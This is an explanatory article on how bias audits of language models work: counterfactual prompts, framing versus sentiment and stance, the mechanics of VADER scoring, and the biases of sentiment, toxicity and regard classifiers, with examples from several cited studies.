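# Why bias audits of language models can find large differences in framing and small differences in sentiment

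## What a bias audit compares

A bias audit tests whether a language model treats people differently according to group membership, such as their race, sex, religion, age or income. Language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, produce text in reply to a written request called a prompt. People use them to draft a CV, ask whether a symptom needs a doctor, or work out what a piece of news means for them. An auditor can learn little about fairness from a single reply, so the auditor gives the model the same request several times, changes only what the prompt reveals about the person, and compares the replies.

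Researchers were testing for bias by changing a person's name and comparing the results before language models existed. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications under different names. Applications with names such as Emily or Greg had a callback rate 50% higher than those with names such as Lakisha or Jamal. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as part of the tradition behind its own audit of ChatGPT. Callbacks are easy to compare because each application either gets one or doesn't. Many auditors of language models also measure outcomes of that kind. Others let the model answer at length, as a chatbot normally does, and must then decide how to measure how much two paragraphs differ.

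### Audits that count decisions or refusals

In New York City, the term "bias audit" has a legal meaning. The city bars employers from screening candidates with automated tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must at a minimum calculate selection or scoring rates and "impact ratios" by sex and by race or ethnicity. The department's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) gives the formulas. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their rate is 40%. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so if the top group's rate were 50%, the ratio for Hispanic women would be 0.8.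 The audit law itself requires no particular action, whatever the ratio. The figures normally come from real applicants, who differ in much besides their group, so a low ratio can reflect the pool of applicants as well as the tool.

Researchers can test for bias by keeping an application the same and changing only the name on it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this with twelve profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage. Five models rated each profile, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Listing a candidate first shifted the ranking by about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference they measured.

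Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, got a similar result in medicine. They gave 24 configurations of 17 models written cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, and recorded a pain rating and a decision about opioids. None of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of model mattered far more. The same reference patient, a White man, received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. Their bounds on the opioid decisions are loose, though. In a smaller study of four models, they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points between patient groups.

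A refusal count is coarser still, since it records only whether the model helped and misses any difference in wording, however large. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put 30 career questions to GPT-4 and a Llama model on behalf of eight kinds of user. Neither model refused anyone, so both look fair on access alone. Yet GPT-4 used almost twice as many hedging words, such as "might" and "could", with younger men (0.73 to 0.77 per 100 words) as with older US-born women (0.40). The hedging result is tentative, because the sample is small and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

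An audit that restricts a model's answers can miss some of its biases. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, gave 30 models multiple-choice questions about ambiguous situations. When "unknown" was an option, models with extra training in following instructions chose it often and looked neutral. When they had to pick one of two people, such models leaned towards the stereotype. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that existing forced-choice tests also missed failures that appeared only in open-ended responses.

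Decision audits also tend to concern third parties, people whom a model ranks for someone else. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards the user "first-person fairness", and they point out that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

### Audits that compare open-ended answers

In an invented example, two users, A and B, ask a chatbot what the latest jobs report means for them. Their prompts are identical except for the opening sentence, in which each names a group they belong to. The model answers A, "Good news for you: employers are hiring. Ask your manager for a raise." It answers B, "Good news for you: employers are hiring. Ask your landlord for more time."

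Neither reply is a refusal or contains a decision that an audit could count. The replies share ten of their thirteen words and have the same tone, but the assumed situations differ. The advice to A presupposes a job and some bargaining power, while the advice to B presupposes a tenant who is struggling with the rent, though neither user had mentioned any of this.

An auditor starts by writing counterfactual prompts, which are identical except for the identity cue, the part that signals a group. The cue can be explicit, such as "I am a student", or indirect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cue: an explicit label, a first name in the chatbot's memory, an earlier conversation with someone from the group, and dialect. The study used 14.8 million prompts asking for advice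 on health, pay and the law, and measured how far each cue shifted the answers from those given without a cue. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 under the same kind of cue, while the shifts for a single group had a correlation of about 0.66 across different kinds of cue. The models could answer only yes, no or a dollar figure, so these results do not carry over directly to paragraphs of advice. Still, an auditor who has tested only names should be cautious about drawing conclusions about how a model treats the group in general.

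A response bundle is the set of answers that one model gives to one question across all the identities. The bundle in the jobs example holds two answers. In the career audit by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, each bundle held eight, one for each combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Working within one bundle at a time keeps the question constant, so the auditor compares replies about promotion only with each other. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues also prescribed a layout and a length of roughly 120 to 150 words, because an auditor can easily mistake a longer answer for one with different content.

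Auditors then score the answers. Some measures score each answer separately, such as sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is) or a count of hedging words. Others, called semantic scores, measure how far apart two answers are in content. They may be based on shared words, on the separate claims in each text, or on embeddings, which are lists of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

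An auditor can also look for one particular feature. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether replies to people in distress blamed the distress on the writer's identity when the post had not. They put a single sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant", in front of an otherwise unchanged social media post and used a second model to check the reply. Refusals and offers of crisis help hardly differed between marginalised and majority identities, but the explanations for the distress did. On one set of posts, Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed the distress to the identity in 8.7% of replies to marginalised writers and 0.3% of replies to majority ones. One of the posts mentioned worry about rent. When it began with "I'm White", the reply referred to "financial worries", but when it began with "I'm an immigrant", a nearly identical sentence referred to "your immigration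 status" instead.

The last step is to reduce the scores to a disparity, a number summarising how far the answers in a bundle differ on some measure. If three answers have tone scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, their disparity is 0.5 when calculated as the range (highest minus lowest), but 0.2 when calculated as the mean absolute deviation (the average distance from their mean of 0.4). When a measure compares answers in pairs, the disparity is usually the average over all pairs. A bundle of n answers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the jobs example has one and a bundle of eight has 28.

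Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, set out formally what an even-handed model would have to satisfy. Let x′ and x″ be two counterfactual prompts, M(x′) and M(x″) the model's answers to them, and t a measure of the difference between two answers. The model has the property of counterfactual invariance if

E[t(M(x′), M(x″))] ≤ ε

The definition requires the expected difference between the two answers to stay within some tolerance ε, but it doesn't specify t, the measure of that difference. A and B received equal treatment if t measures the gap in tone, but they may not have if it measures a distance in content.

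As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, their definition compares single pairs, but a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Some disparity therefore appears even when nothing about identity changes, and an auditor needs to know the size of this noise floor to interpret a raw figure. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows a related problem with small changes of wording. Swapping the patient's gender in a set of medical exam questions changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing a sentence without changing the gender did so 14.1% of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

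Xu and colleagues count a difference between two groups only if the model's answers are less alike across the groups than within them. They ask the model k versions of a question for each group, for instance by using several names per group. This gives k² pairs of answers from different groups and k(k − 1) pairs from the same group, or 100 and 90 pairs when k is 10. For the jobs report, the auditor would have to ask on behalf of A and B many times. If A's prompt also produces the landlord advice in half the runs, the contrast between the two replies above was due to chance.

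### Equal tone, different content

A difference well above the noise floor is not necessarily a harm. If B's prompt had mentioned three months of unpaid rent, the advice about the landlord would have been good. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 are based on the idea that groups should be treated the same. Sometimes that idea is factually wrong. The compulsory draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, so a model that describes it as applying equally to both is mistaken. An auditor can use a disparity to choose which answers to read, but still has to judge whether the difference between them is unfair.

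As in the jobs example, auditors who score the same bundles for content and tone can find clear differences in content but very small differences in tone. *GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how models explain news stories to different readers, found this pattern. A model that passes an audit of tone may therefore still give its users quite different accounts of the same event.

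Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. The models may really keep their tone steady while they adapt the substance to the reader. The tone score may be too crude to register what changed, since a tool that looks up cheerful and gloomy words gets little information from "manager" and "landlord". The comparison itself may also be flawed. The gap between two sentiment scores and the distance between two texts are measured on different scales, so 0.05 on one is not necessarily a smaller difference than 0.5 on the other.

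## Framing, sentiment and stance are different things

An auditor who reports that a model changed its framing but kept its tone needs separate definitions of the two, because the finding would be impossible if framing only meant how favourable a text is. The definition that political communication researchers use most often covers much more than favourability.

### The four functions of a frame

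Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing in terms of selection and salience. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, for example by placing them prominently or repeating them. In doing so, a text can promote:

- a problem definition (what is happening, and with what costs and benefits);
- a causal interpretation (what is behind the problem);
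- a moral evaluation (who or what deserves praise or blame);
- a treatment recommendation (what to do about it).

Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Stories that used it presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression, and recommended U.S. support for the other side. A frame need not do all four, and many sentences in a text do none of them.

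Of the four functions, only moral evaluation comes close to sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is), because a writer who condemns or praises someone tends to use words like "reckless" or "brave". A writer can name a different cause or remedy without using such words. "Unemployment rose because interest rates went up" is about as negative as "Unemployment rose because factories moved abroad", but the first might lead a reader to blame the central bank and the second to blame foreign competition.

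Even moral evaluation differs from sentiment. "The minister knew about the leak and told no one" blames somebody in neutral language, while "It was a miserable, freezing weekend" is negative but blames nobody.

Frames also work by leaving things out. According to Entman, the American news frame before the 1991 Gulf War included only two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later, and left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A sentiment tool cannot detect this kind of omission because it scores only the words in the text.

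Entman complained that people who analyse news coverage often add up the positive and negative messages and take the total as the meaning, ignoring which messages stand out and how they fit together. He was writing about human coders, but the complaint applies equally to software that averages the sentiment of words.

Some definitions of framing do include tone. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) lists tone among the choices that can bias a news story's framing, along with the details, perspectives and background that a journalist includes or omits. The system it describes still labels an article's tone separately from its political lean. Under this broader definition, two articles with the same tone can still differ in the other parts of their framing.

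Entman points out that people bring their own frames to what they read, so the text's framing may not influence them. A bias audit examines only the text, so it can show that a model framed a story differently for two people, but not that they formed different opinions as a result.

### Emphasis framing and equivalence framing

Psychologists often use "framing" to mean something narrower. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Most of the students (72%) chose the certain option.

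Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes, this time described by the number of deaths. Under the certain option, 400 people would die. The gamble had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as losing 400.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes equivalence framing (Druckman's term is "equivalency" framing) from emphasis framing, which is what most scholars of news mean by framing. Equivalence framing describes the same facts in logically equivalent ways, such as "5% unemployment" and "95% employment". Emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations. For example, a speaker can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety, and neither description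 is a rewording of the other. In one experiment that Druckman cites, people tended to support government spending on the poor when they heard it would help poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they heard it would raise taxes.

Entman used the disease problem to illustrate framing without distinguishing equivalence framing from emphasis framing, but the distinction matters for bias audits. Equivalence framing usually puts the same information in positive or negative terms, such as "saved" or "die", so it changes the tone. If a model reframed its answers this way, a sentiment score should register at least some of the change. Emphasis framing can leave the tone unchanged, as when an answer about the rally shifts its focus from free speech to public safety but stays neutral. When an audit finds that framing differs but sentiment hardly does, the framing differences are most likely differences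 in emphasis.

The boundary between equivalence framing and emphasis framing is not always clear. In an old survey that Druckman discusses, 36% of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States to report the news as they saw it. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered a question about whether a country like Russia should let American reporters in. The question about communist reporters had the same wording both times, which looks like equivalence framing. Druckman thinks it is better described as emphasis framing, because the earlier question makes people think about even-handedness. Counterfactual prompts have a similar structure, with the identity cue in place of the earlier question.

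### Labelling frames in the news

If framing and favourability are different, people should be able to label them separately. *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) contains several thousand American newspaper articles about immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage, labelled by frame. Its 15 categories, called framing dimensions, include economics, morality, legality, health and safety, and "other". Annotators highlighted the passages that suggested each dimension and chose a primary frame for each article.

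None of these labels records whether an article is for or against anything. Card and colleagues note that supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage may both try to make it a question of politics, law or ethics. They also stress that framing is present in language that seems neutral.

People often disagree about frames, however. Two annotators who read the same *Denver Post* editorial on immigration agreed about which passages were economic, but one labelled the opening paragraph as policy prescription and the other as public opinion. Agreement on the exact passages was low, between 0.08 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Card and colleagues consider that measure too harsh for their purposes, because annotators had little guidance on where a passage should start and end. Agreement on the primary frame was much higher, and on immigration it was better in the later round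 of coding. Card and colleagues also attribute some of the disagreement to differences in how people read a text. This disagreement gives auditors a reason to check how consistent the labels are before comparing them across groups.

The same team recorded tone as a separate label. In *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014) reported on 730 immigration articles that coders had labelled as positive, negative or neutral. An article was positive if advocates for immigrants would be pleased to see it, and the researchers also call the label a "position cue". "Tone" here therefore means stance, the position a text takes for or against a specific target, rather than sentiment.

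The team's later instructions for coders, the *Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020), contain examples of the difference. A report that a tobacco company provides local jobs counts as pro-smoking, while a report that tobacco taxes should strengthen the state's economy counts as anti-smoking. Both are positive in tone and about economics, so they share a sentiment and a frame but take opposite sides. Descriptions of immigrants suffering or dying while crossing the border count as favourable to immigration, even when the wording is grim, because they invite sympathy.

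Coders can therefore record a frame and a position separately, but the two may not vary independently in practice. Some frames may appear mostly in articles that take one side. In 2014 the team suspected such a link and planned to test for it after labelling more articles.

### Sentiment as a substitute for stance

To learn what people think about a politician or a protest, researchers often run a sentiment tool on what those people wrote. Two political scientists tested how well this works on three sets of texts.

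The two political scientists started with a study of tweets about the 2017 Women's March, a protest against the incoming Trump administration. That study had used VADER, a tool that scores a text from -1 to 1 with a list of positive and negative words, and had treated positive tweets as approval of the march. But people can also support a protest by being angry about what it opposes. They labelled 20,000 of the tweets by hand for both sentiment and stance, then trained a classifier on the stance labels and applied it to the rest. Approval was so common that even a negatively worded tweet was more likely to support the march than to oppose it.

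Next they took 7,146 survey answers that mentioned Donald Trump. Sentiment and stance had a correlation of 0.51. A classifier trained to recognise sentiment had an F1 score of 0.875 on sentiment but only 0.724 when they used it to identify stance. (F1 combines how many of a classifier's positive calls are right with how many of the true cases it finds. Its maximum is 1.) The same kind of classifier scored 0.854 on stance when they trained it on stance. Some of the mismatch may come from the rough labels. An answer counted as positive if it responded to a question about what made the person proud or hopeful, and negative if the question was about anger or worry.

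The hand-labelled tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court are stronger evidence. Both sides were furious, and the correlation between sentiment and stance was 0.03. The best sentiment classifier scored 0.954 on sentiment, but none of the sentiment tools did much better than chance at telling supporters from opponents. A classifier trained on stance scored 0.938 at that task. A more accurate sentiment tool would not have helped, because it would still have measured sentiment rather than stance.

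The choice of measure also affected comparisons between groups. When the researchers measured stance directly, conservative users were far more likely than liberal users to support Kavanaugh. When they used the best sentiment classifier instead, people of all political views seemed to dislike the nomination about equally. A bias audit that relies on sentiment could also miss a large difference between groups. The problem may differ in size for chatbots, which usually write more calmly than these users, who were angry and writing about bitter disputes.

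Stance is also different from framing. Two people can both support a carbon tax, one because it would reduce asthma and the other because it would pay for schools. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) scored models on stance, framing and sentiment in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*. For stance, they asked 13 models for an opinion on 62 political statements and scored how far each model agreed with each one. For framing, they had four models write news headlines on 11 topics and sorted the headlines by Boydstun and colleagues' framing dimensions. Each headline prompt specified which side to take, so if two models framed headlines for the same side differently, assigned stance does not explain the difference. They also scored sentiment towards the people and organisations in the headlines. Because that sentiment has a target, it partly measures stance too.

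### Changing the frame and the tone separately

An invented news item makes it possible to change the frame and the tone one at a time:

"The river flooded 300 homes. Builders had covered the marsh, so the water had nowhere to go. The council should restore the marsh."

The table gives four other versions, sorted by how they compare with this one.

| | Same tone | Different tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Same frame** | "Water from the river entered 300 homes. With houses on the marsh, it could not drain. The council should bring the marsh back." | "On a dreadful, heartbreaking night, the river flooded 300 homes. Builders had covered the marsh, so the water had nowhere to go. The council should restore the marsh." |
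| **Different frame** | "The river flooded 300 homes. Residents had kept their old doors, so the water had a way in. They should fit flood doors." | "On a dreadful, heartbreaking night, the river flooded 300 homes. Residents had kept their old doors, so the water had a way in. They should fit flood doors." |

A sentiment score can miss the change in the version with the same tone and a different frame. That version reports the same event just as calmly, but the cause is now the residents' doors and the residents have to pay for the remedy. Such differences can affect whom readers hold responsible. Boydstun and colleagues (2014) describe earlier research by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar on news about poverty. People who saw stories about unemployed individuals were more likely to blame poverty on personal failings, while those who saw stories about national unemployment rates were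 more likely to blame the government or other outside forces.

In the version where neither changes, most of the wording is new, but the cause and the remedy are the same, so a reader would learn the same things from it.

A writer can easily reframe a text without changing its tone, but a large change of tone tends to change the framing somewhat too. Calling the builders "shameless" instead of calling the night "dreadful" would have lowered the sentiment, but it would also have added a moral evaluation, which is part of the frame. Even "heartbreaking" draws some attention to the victims' suffering, and a strict reader of Entman could count that as a small change of emphasis.

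Some words change both framing and sentiment. If the item began "The flooding crisis has reached 300 homes", the word "crisis" would define the problem as urgent and suggest that somebody should act quickly. It is also plainly negative. An auditor can't sensibly divide the word between framing and sentiment, so it should count towards both. Similarly, in the *Policy Frames Codebook*, a reference to the current state of the border is neutral by itself, but a description of the border as a major security threat counts as anti-immigration. That description also introduces a security frame and is more alarming.

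Two frames can be equally positive or negative in tone and still differ, even when that tone is strong. One answer might describe events at a border as a humanitarian crisis and another as a security crisis. Both descriptions are alarming, but the first suggests a need for shelter and doctors, while the second suggests a need for guards. Two answers that an auditor finds equally negative may therefore be negative about different things.

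### Other meanings of "framing" in AI research

Papers about language models use the word in at least two other ways, and their figures can easily be mistaken for evidence about emphasis.

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, use "framing" for the wording of the prompt. They compare, for example, "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", which they treat as one stereotype in two wordings. (Strictly, the two are not equivalent, since a person can be both rational and emotional.) They measure a model's bias on a set of positively worded prompts, P⁺, and on a matching set of negatively worded ones, P⁻. The "framing disparity" is the difference:

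FD = Bias(P⁺) − Bias(P⁻)

On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes, bias was on average about twice as large with negative wording. On a set of open-ended prompts about stereotypes, however, all eight models in the main comparison gave harmful answers more often when the wording was positive. These results are a good reason to test more than one wording. But the framing here is in the auditor's prompt, while an audit of emphasis examines the model's answer, so a large framing disparity in this sense is not evidence that a model explains the news differently to different people.

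Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, do examine what models write, but they define a change of framing as a change of sentiment. They had four models summarise news interviews and product reviews, and used another model to label each source text and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. Their score is the share of cases in which the two labels differ:

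φ = (1/n) Σ 1[f_c ≠ f_s]

Here n is the number of cases, f_c is the label of the source text, f_s is the label of the summary, and 1[…] equals one when the labels differ and zero when they match. The average across the models and both kinds of text was 21.86%. The measure is a reasonable way to check whether a summary is more or less favourable than the original, which matters to someone deciding whether to buy a product.

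The same definition would not work in an audit that compares framing with sentiment. Suppose an auditor applied it to pairs of answers, and the labelling model judged both the item that blames the builders and the one that blames the residents' doors negative. The score would be zero, and the auditor would conclude that the two had the same framing. This definition makes it impossible for an audit to find a change of framing without a change of sentiment.

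## How sentiment scores are computed and what they leave out

A sentiment score reflects only the features of a text that the tool uses, so an auditor needs to know how the tool works before drawing strong conclusions from a small difference. VADER, which Haque and colleagues used in their news audit, is simple enough to work through by hand.

### How VADER scores a text

VADER starts from a list of rated words. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms and had ten people rate each one from -4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). The raters saw each term without a sentence around it. Just over 7,500 terms had a non-zero average and enough agreement among the raters to stay on the list. "Great" has a rating of 3.1, "good" 1.9, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" -2.5. Any word not on the list counts as zero.

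VADER then adjusts the ratings for context. Hutto and Gilbert found the rules by studying 800 tweets, and they estimated the size of several effects by asking people to rate variations of the same tweet. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the exact numbers for one widely used version:

- An intensifier such as "very" moves the rating of the next word 0.293 further from zero, and a word such as "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer.
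- A negation such as "not" among the three preceding words multiplies the rating by -0.74.
- Capital letters move a rating 0.733 further from zero, unless the whole text is in capitals.
- The word "but" halves the ratings before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.
- Each exclamation mark, up to a maximum of four, moves the total 0.292 further from zero.

The sum of the adjusted ratings is s. VADER converts it to a "compound score" between -1 and 1:

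compound = s / √(s² + 15)

The table applies the rules to "good" in a sentence with no other rated words.

| Wording | Sum s | Compound score |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| very good | 2.19 | 0.49 |
| GOOD | 2.63 | 0.56 |
| good!!! | 2.78 | 0.58 |
| not good | -1.41 | -0.34 |
| not very good | -1.62 | -0.39 |

The rules are only approximate. "Not very good" gets a lower score than "not good", although many readers would find it milder.

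Both answers in the jobs example begin "Good news for you" and differ only in the advice. If "good" is the only rated word, s is 1.9 and the score is 0.44 for both, so the difference is exactly zero. B's advice to ask the landlord for more time contains an intensifier, "more", but it has no effect because no rated word follows it. The model could have given B any other advice without changing the score, as long as none of the new words had a rating.

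Whether 0.44 counts as positive depends on the threshold. Hutto and Gilbert treat scores between -0.05 and 0.05 as neutral, but the *About the Scoring* page of vaderSentiment's documentation gives the limits as -0.5 and 0.5, perhaps by mistake. With the wider limits, both of these cheerful answers would count as neutral.

### Why long friendly answers get similar scores

The compound score flattens out as s grows. Sums of 4, 8 and 16 give scores of 0.72, 0.90 and 0.97. If A's answer has a sum of 16 and B's has a sum of 8, A's answer is twice as positive by VADER's count, but their compound scores differ by only 0.07. A chatbot can easily reach such sums in a few friendly paragraphs, since nine uses of "good" add up to 17.1.

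The score is much more sensitive when the sum is near zero. Adding "horrible" twice lowers the score of a balanced text, whose sum is zero, from 0 to -0.79, but it lowers the score of a text with a sum of 16 only from 0.97 to 0.94. A small sentiment disparity among very friendly answers is therefore weak evidence that their tone is the same, and a large disparity among balanced answers may come from a couple of words.

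Length also affects the score, because VADER adds ratings up instead of averaging them. A text with one "good" in every sentence scores 0.44 if it has one sentence and 0.93 if it has five. In the version by Hutto and colleagues, the "but" rule applies to the whole text, so a single "but" in the opening sentence multiplies every later rating by 1.5, even several paragraphs on.

Hutto and Gilbert designed VADER for shorter texts. On tweets, its scores correlated with the average rating of 20 people about as well as a single person's ratings did (0.881 and 0.888, respectively). They also tested it on film reviews, product reviews and newspaper editorials, but they split these into pieces of about a sentence. Their results are good evidence that VADER works on short, opinionated texts, but don't show how well it works on several paragraphs of polite advice.

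### Trained classifiers, toxicity and regard

A trained sentiment classifier learns from texts that people have labelled as positive or negative, so it can pick up on word combinations and on words that nobody thought to put in a fixed list. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared three tools with human ratings of 100 sentences written by a language model. A simple count of positive and negative words correlated with the human ratings at 0.67. The trained tools did modestly better, with 0.75 for Google's commercial tool and 0.79 for a classifier built on the language model BERT.

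A trained classifier still reduces a text to one number for tone. That number is often the estimated probability that the text is positive rather than a measure of how positive it is, so a mildly pleasant answer and a gushing one can both score close to 1. The classifier might also give the two answers about jobs different scores if "landlord" appeared mostly in complaints in its training data. The difference in sentiment scores would then come from the topic of the answers rather than their tone.

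Toxicity classifiers estimate how abusive a text is. Perspective API, a widely used one, has separate scores for insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. These scores can detect a single slur in an otherwise pleasant answer, which a sentiment score might miss. They are of little use for comparing polite answers, such as the two jobs answers, because all of them should score near zero.

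Regard is closer to what a bias audit is meant to measure. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* as a measure of how a text makes a demographic group look, given how society sees the things the text mentions. They ran two sentiment tools on the sentence "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years", where XYZ stands for a group. Both rated it neutral because it contains no emotional words, but it plainly makes XYZ look bad. Sentiment and regard can even be opposites, as in "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone", which has negative sentiment because it is sad but positive regard for XYZ.

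To find out how often this matters, Sheng and colleagues had people label sentences by two language models for both sentiment and regard. In sentences about how a person was known or described, the two labels had a correlation of 0.95. In sentences about a person's job, the correlation was only 0.70, because people usually describe jobs in neutral words even when the jobs differ in status. VADER's scores correlated with the regard labels at 0.69 in the descriptions and 0.54 in the job sentences. When the researchers applied an automatic regard classifier to GPT-2 text, they found larger gaps between groups in negative scores than they did with VADER. They concluded that audits based mainly on sentiment may underestimate bias.

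The team trained the regard classifier, a first attempt, on 212 sentences and tested it on 30, and it was right a little under 80% of the time. Even a perfect classifier would be of limited use in auditing advice, because regard applies to texts that portray someone. The answers about jobs don't describe A or B. The advice about the landlord assumes that B is short of money, but a regard classifier would probably score it as neutral.

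### When the tool reacts to the identity

If an answer repeats the user's identity ("As an immigrant, you may find..."), the scoring tool rather than the model could cause a difference in scores. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 systems entered in a competition to rate sentiment and emotion, using pairs of sentences that should get the same score, such as "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry".

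More than 75% of the systems consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender or race. Of the 36 that rated sentiment, 29 gave significantly higher scores to sentences with European American names, such as Amanda, than to the same sentences with African American names, such as Ebony. Only four did the reverse. The average differences were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although changing one word could shift a score by as much as 0.34. Even these small averages matter in an audit, because the tool alone could produce a reported gap of 0.02 between two groups. Accuracy wasn't much protection, since most of the systems with no significant bias did poorly on ordinary tweets.

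Huang and colleagues included the simple word count in their comparison partly for this reason. A list of opinion words contains no names, countries or occupations, so mentioning one cannot by itself lower the score. But some identity labels include words with negative ratings. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, put terms for disabilities into neutral and emotional sentences and compared the scores with those of sentences that mentioned no group. Clinical terms, such as "depression" and "hearing loss", lowered VADER's score by 0.25 on average, probably because "depression" and "loss" are negative words in any context. Everyday terms, such as "deaf" and "autistic", lowered it by only 0.05 but lowered the score of another tool, TextBlob, by 0.21.

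Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the tools they tested are biased against disabled people, but their evidence against Google's sentiment tool is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Clinical terms lowered its score by 0.04, while ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "big" lowered it by 0.05. The effect on toxicity scores was much clearer. When the researchers put everyday disability terms into real social media posts, one classifier gave the posts an average toxicity of 0.48, compared with 0.08 for the same posts with terms such as "non-disabled".

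Regard may be less prone to this problem. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of the texts used in bias tests, compared several scoring tools on Reddit comments about different groups. Perspective API's scores differed most between groups, especially for race and sexual orientation. Sentiment scores differed in the same direction, while regard stayed fairly stable. The comments about each group may have differed, so this comparison is less conclusive than a test with matched sentences.

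A sentiment tool can also be biased when the text contains no identity words. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports that common classifiers underestimate the sentiment and emotions in texts written by men. A chatbot's answers have no male or female author, but the same bias could affect their scores if the model imitates the user's writing style.

The most obvious source of error is the identity words themselves, which an auditor can replace with a placeholder before scoring. Sheng and colleagues did this for their human annotators, who saw "XYZ" instead of the group's name. Otherwise, a label such as "working poor", one of the identities in Haque and colleagues' audit, could lower an answer's score every time the model repeated it, regardless of the answer's tone towards the reader.

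### Sentiment towards a named target

Even an unbiased score for a whole text doesn't show whom the positive and negative words describe. Suppose a model explains a strike to one user with "The strikers are brave and the company is greedy", and to another with "The company is brave and the strikers are greedy". The sentences take opposite sides, but VADER gives them the same score because they contain the same words.

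Target-oriented sentiment tools address this by rating the attitude towards one person or organisation at a time. In an example from *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), a man named Bocheński calls somebody else "incredibly brave". The sentence is positive overall, but its label for Bocheński is neutral because the praise is for another person. In the strike example, such a tool should find a large difference in sentiment towards the company and an equally large difference in the opposite direction towards the strikers.

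If the auditor controls the text, a score for the whole text can be enough. For *BIPOLAR*, Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025) wrote pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine that differed only in which country did something, such as attacking. They asked five language models to rate each statement's sentiment from 0 to 100. Since only the country changed, they could treat any difference in the average ratings as bias towards one side. All five models gave higher average ratings when Ukraine was the country acting, for both friendly and hostile acts. The audited models do the scoring in this design, so the results describe how they judge statements, and they may not show the same bias when they write their own.

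When answers are open-ended, the auditor has to choose which targets to score, and the important difference may not involve any of them. The jobs answers express no attitude towards the manager or the landlord and the same sentiment towards the user, so a targeted score would not show the change in advice either.

### From scores to a disparity

After scoring every answer, the auditor needs a single number for how much the scores differ. With two groups, the simplest choice is the difference between their average scores, which Filip and colleagues used for Ukraine and Russia. Some auditors measure only negative sentiment. *Position is Power* (2025) compares the negative sentiment in models' descriptions of demographic groups, because negative wording is a sign of potential harm.

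When Haque and colleagues compare more than two groups, they use the range and the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average distance of the scores from their mean.

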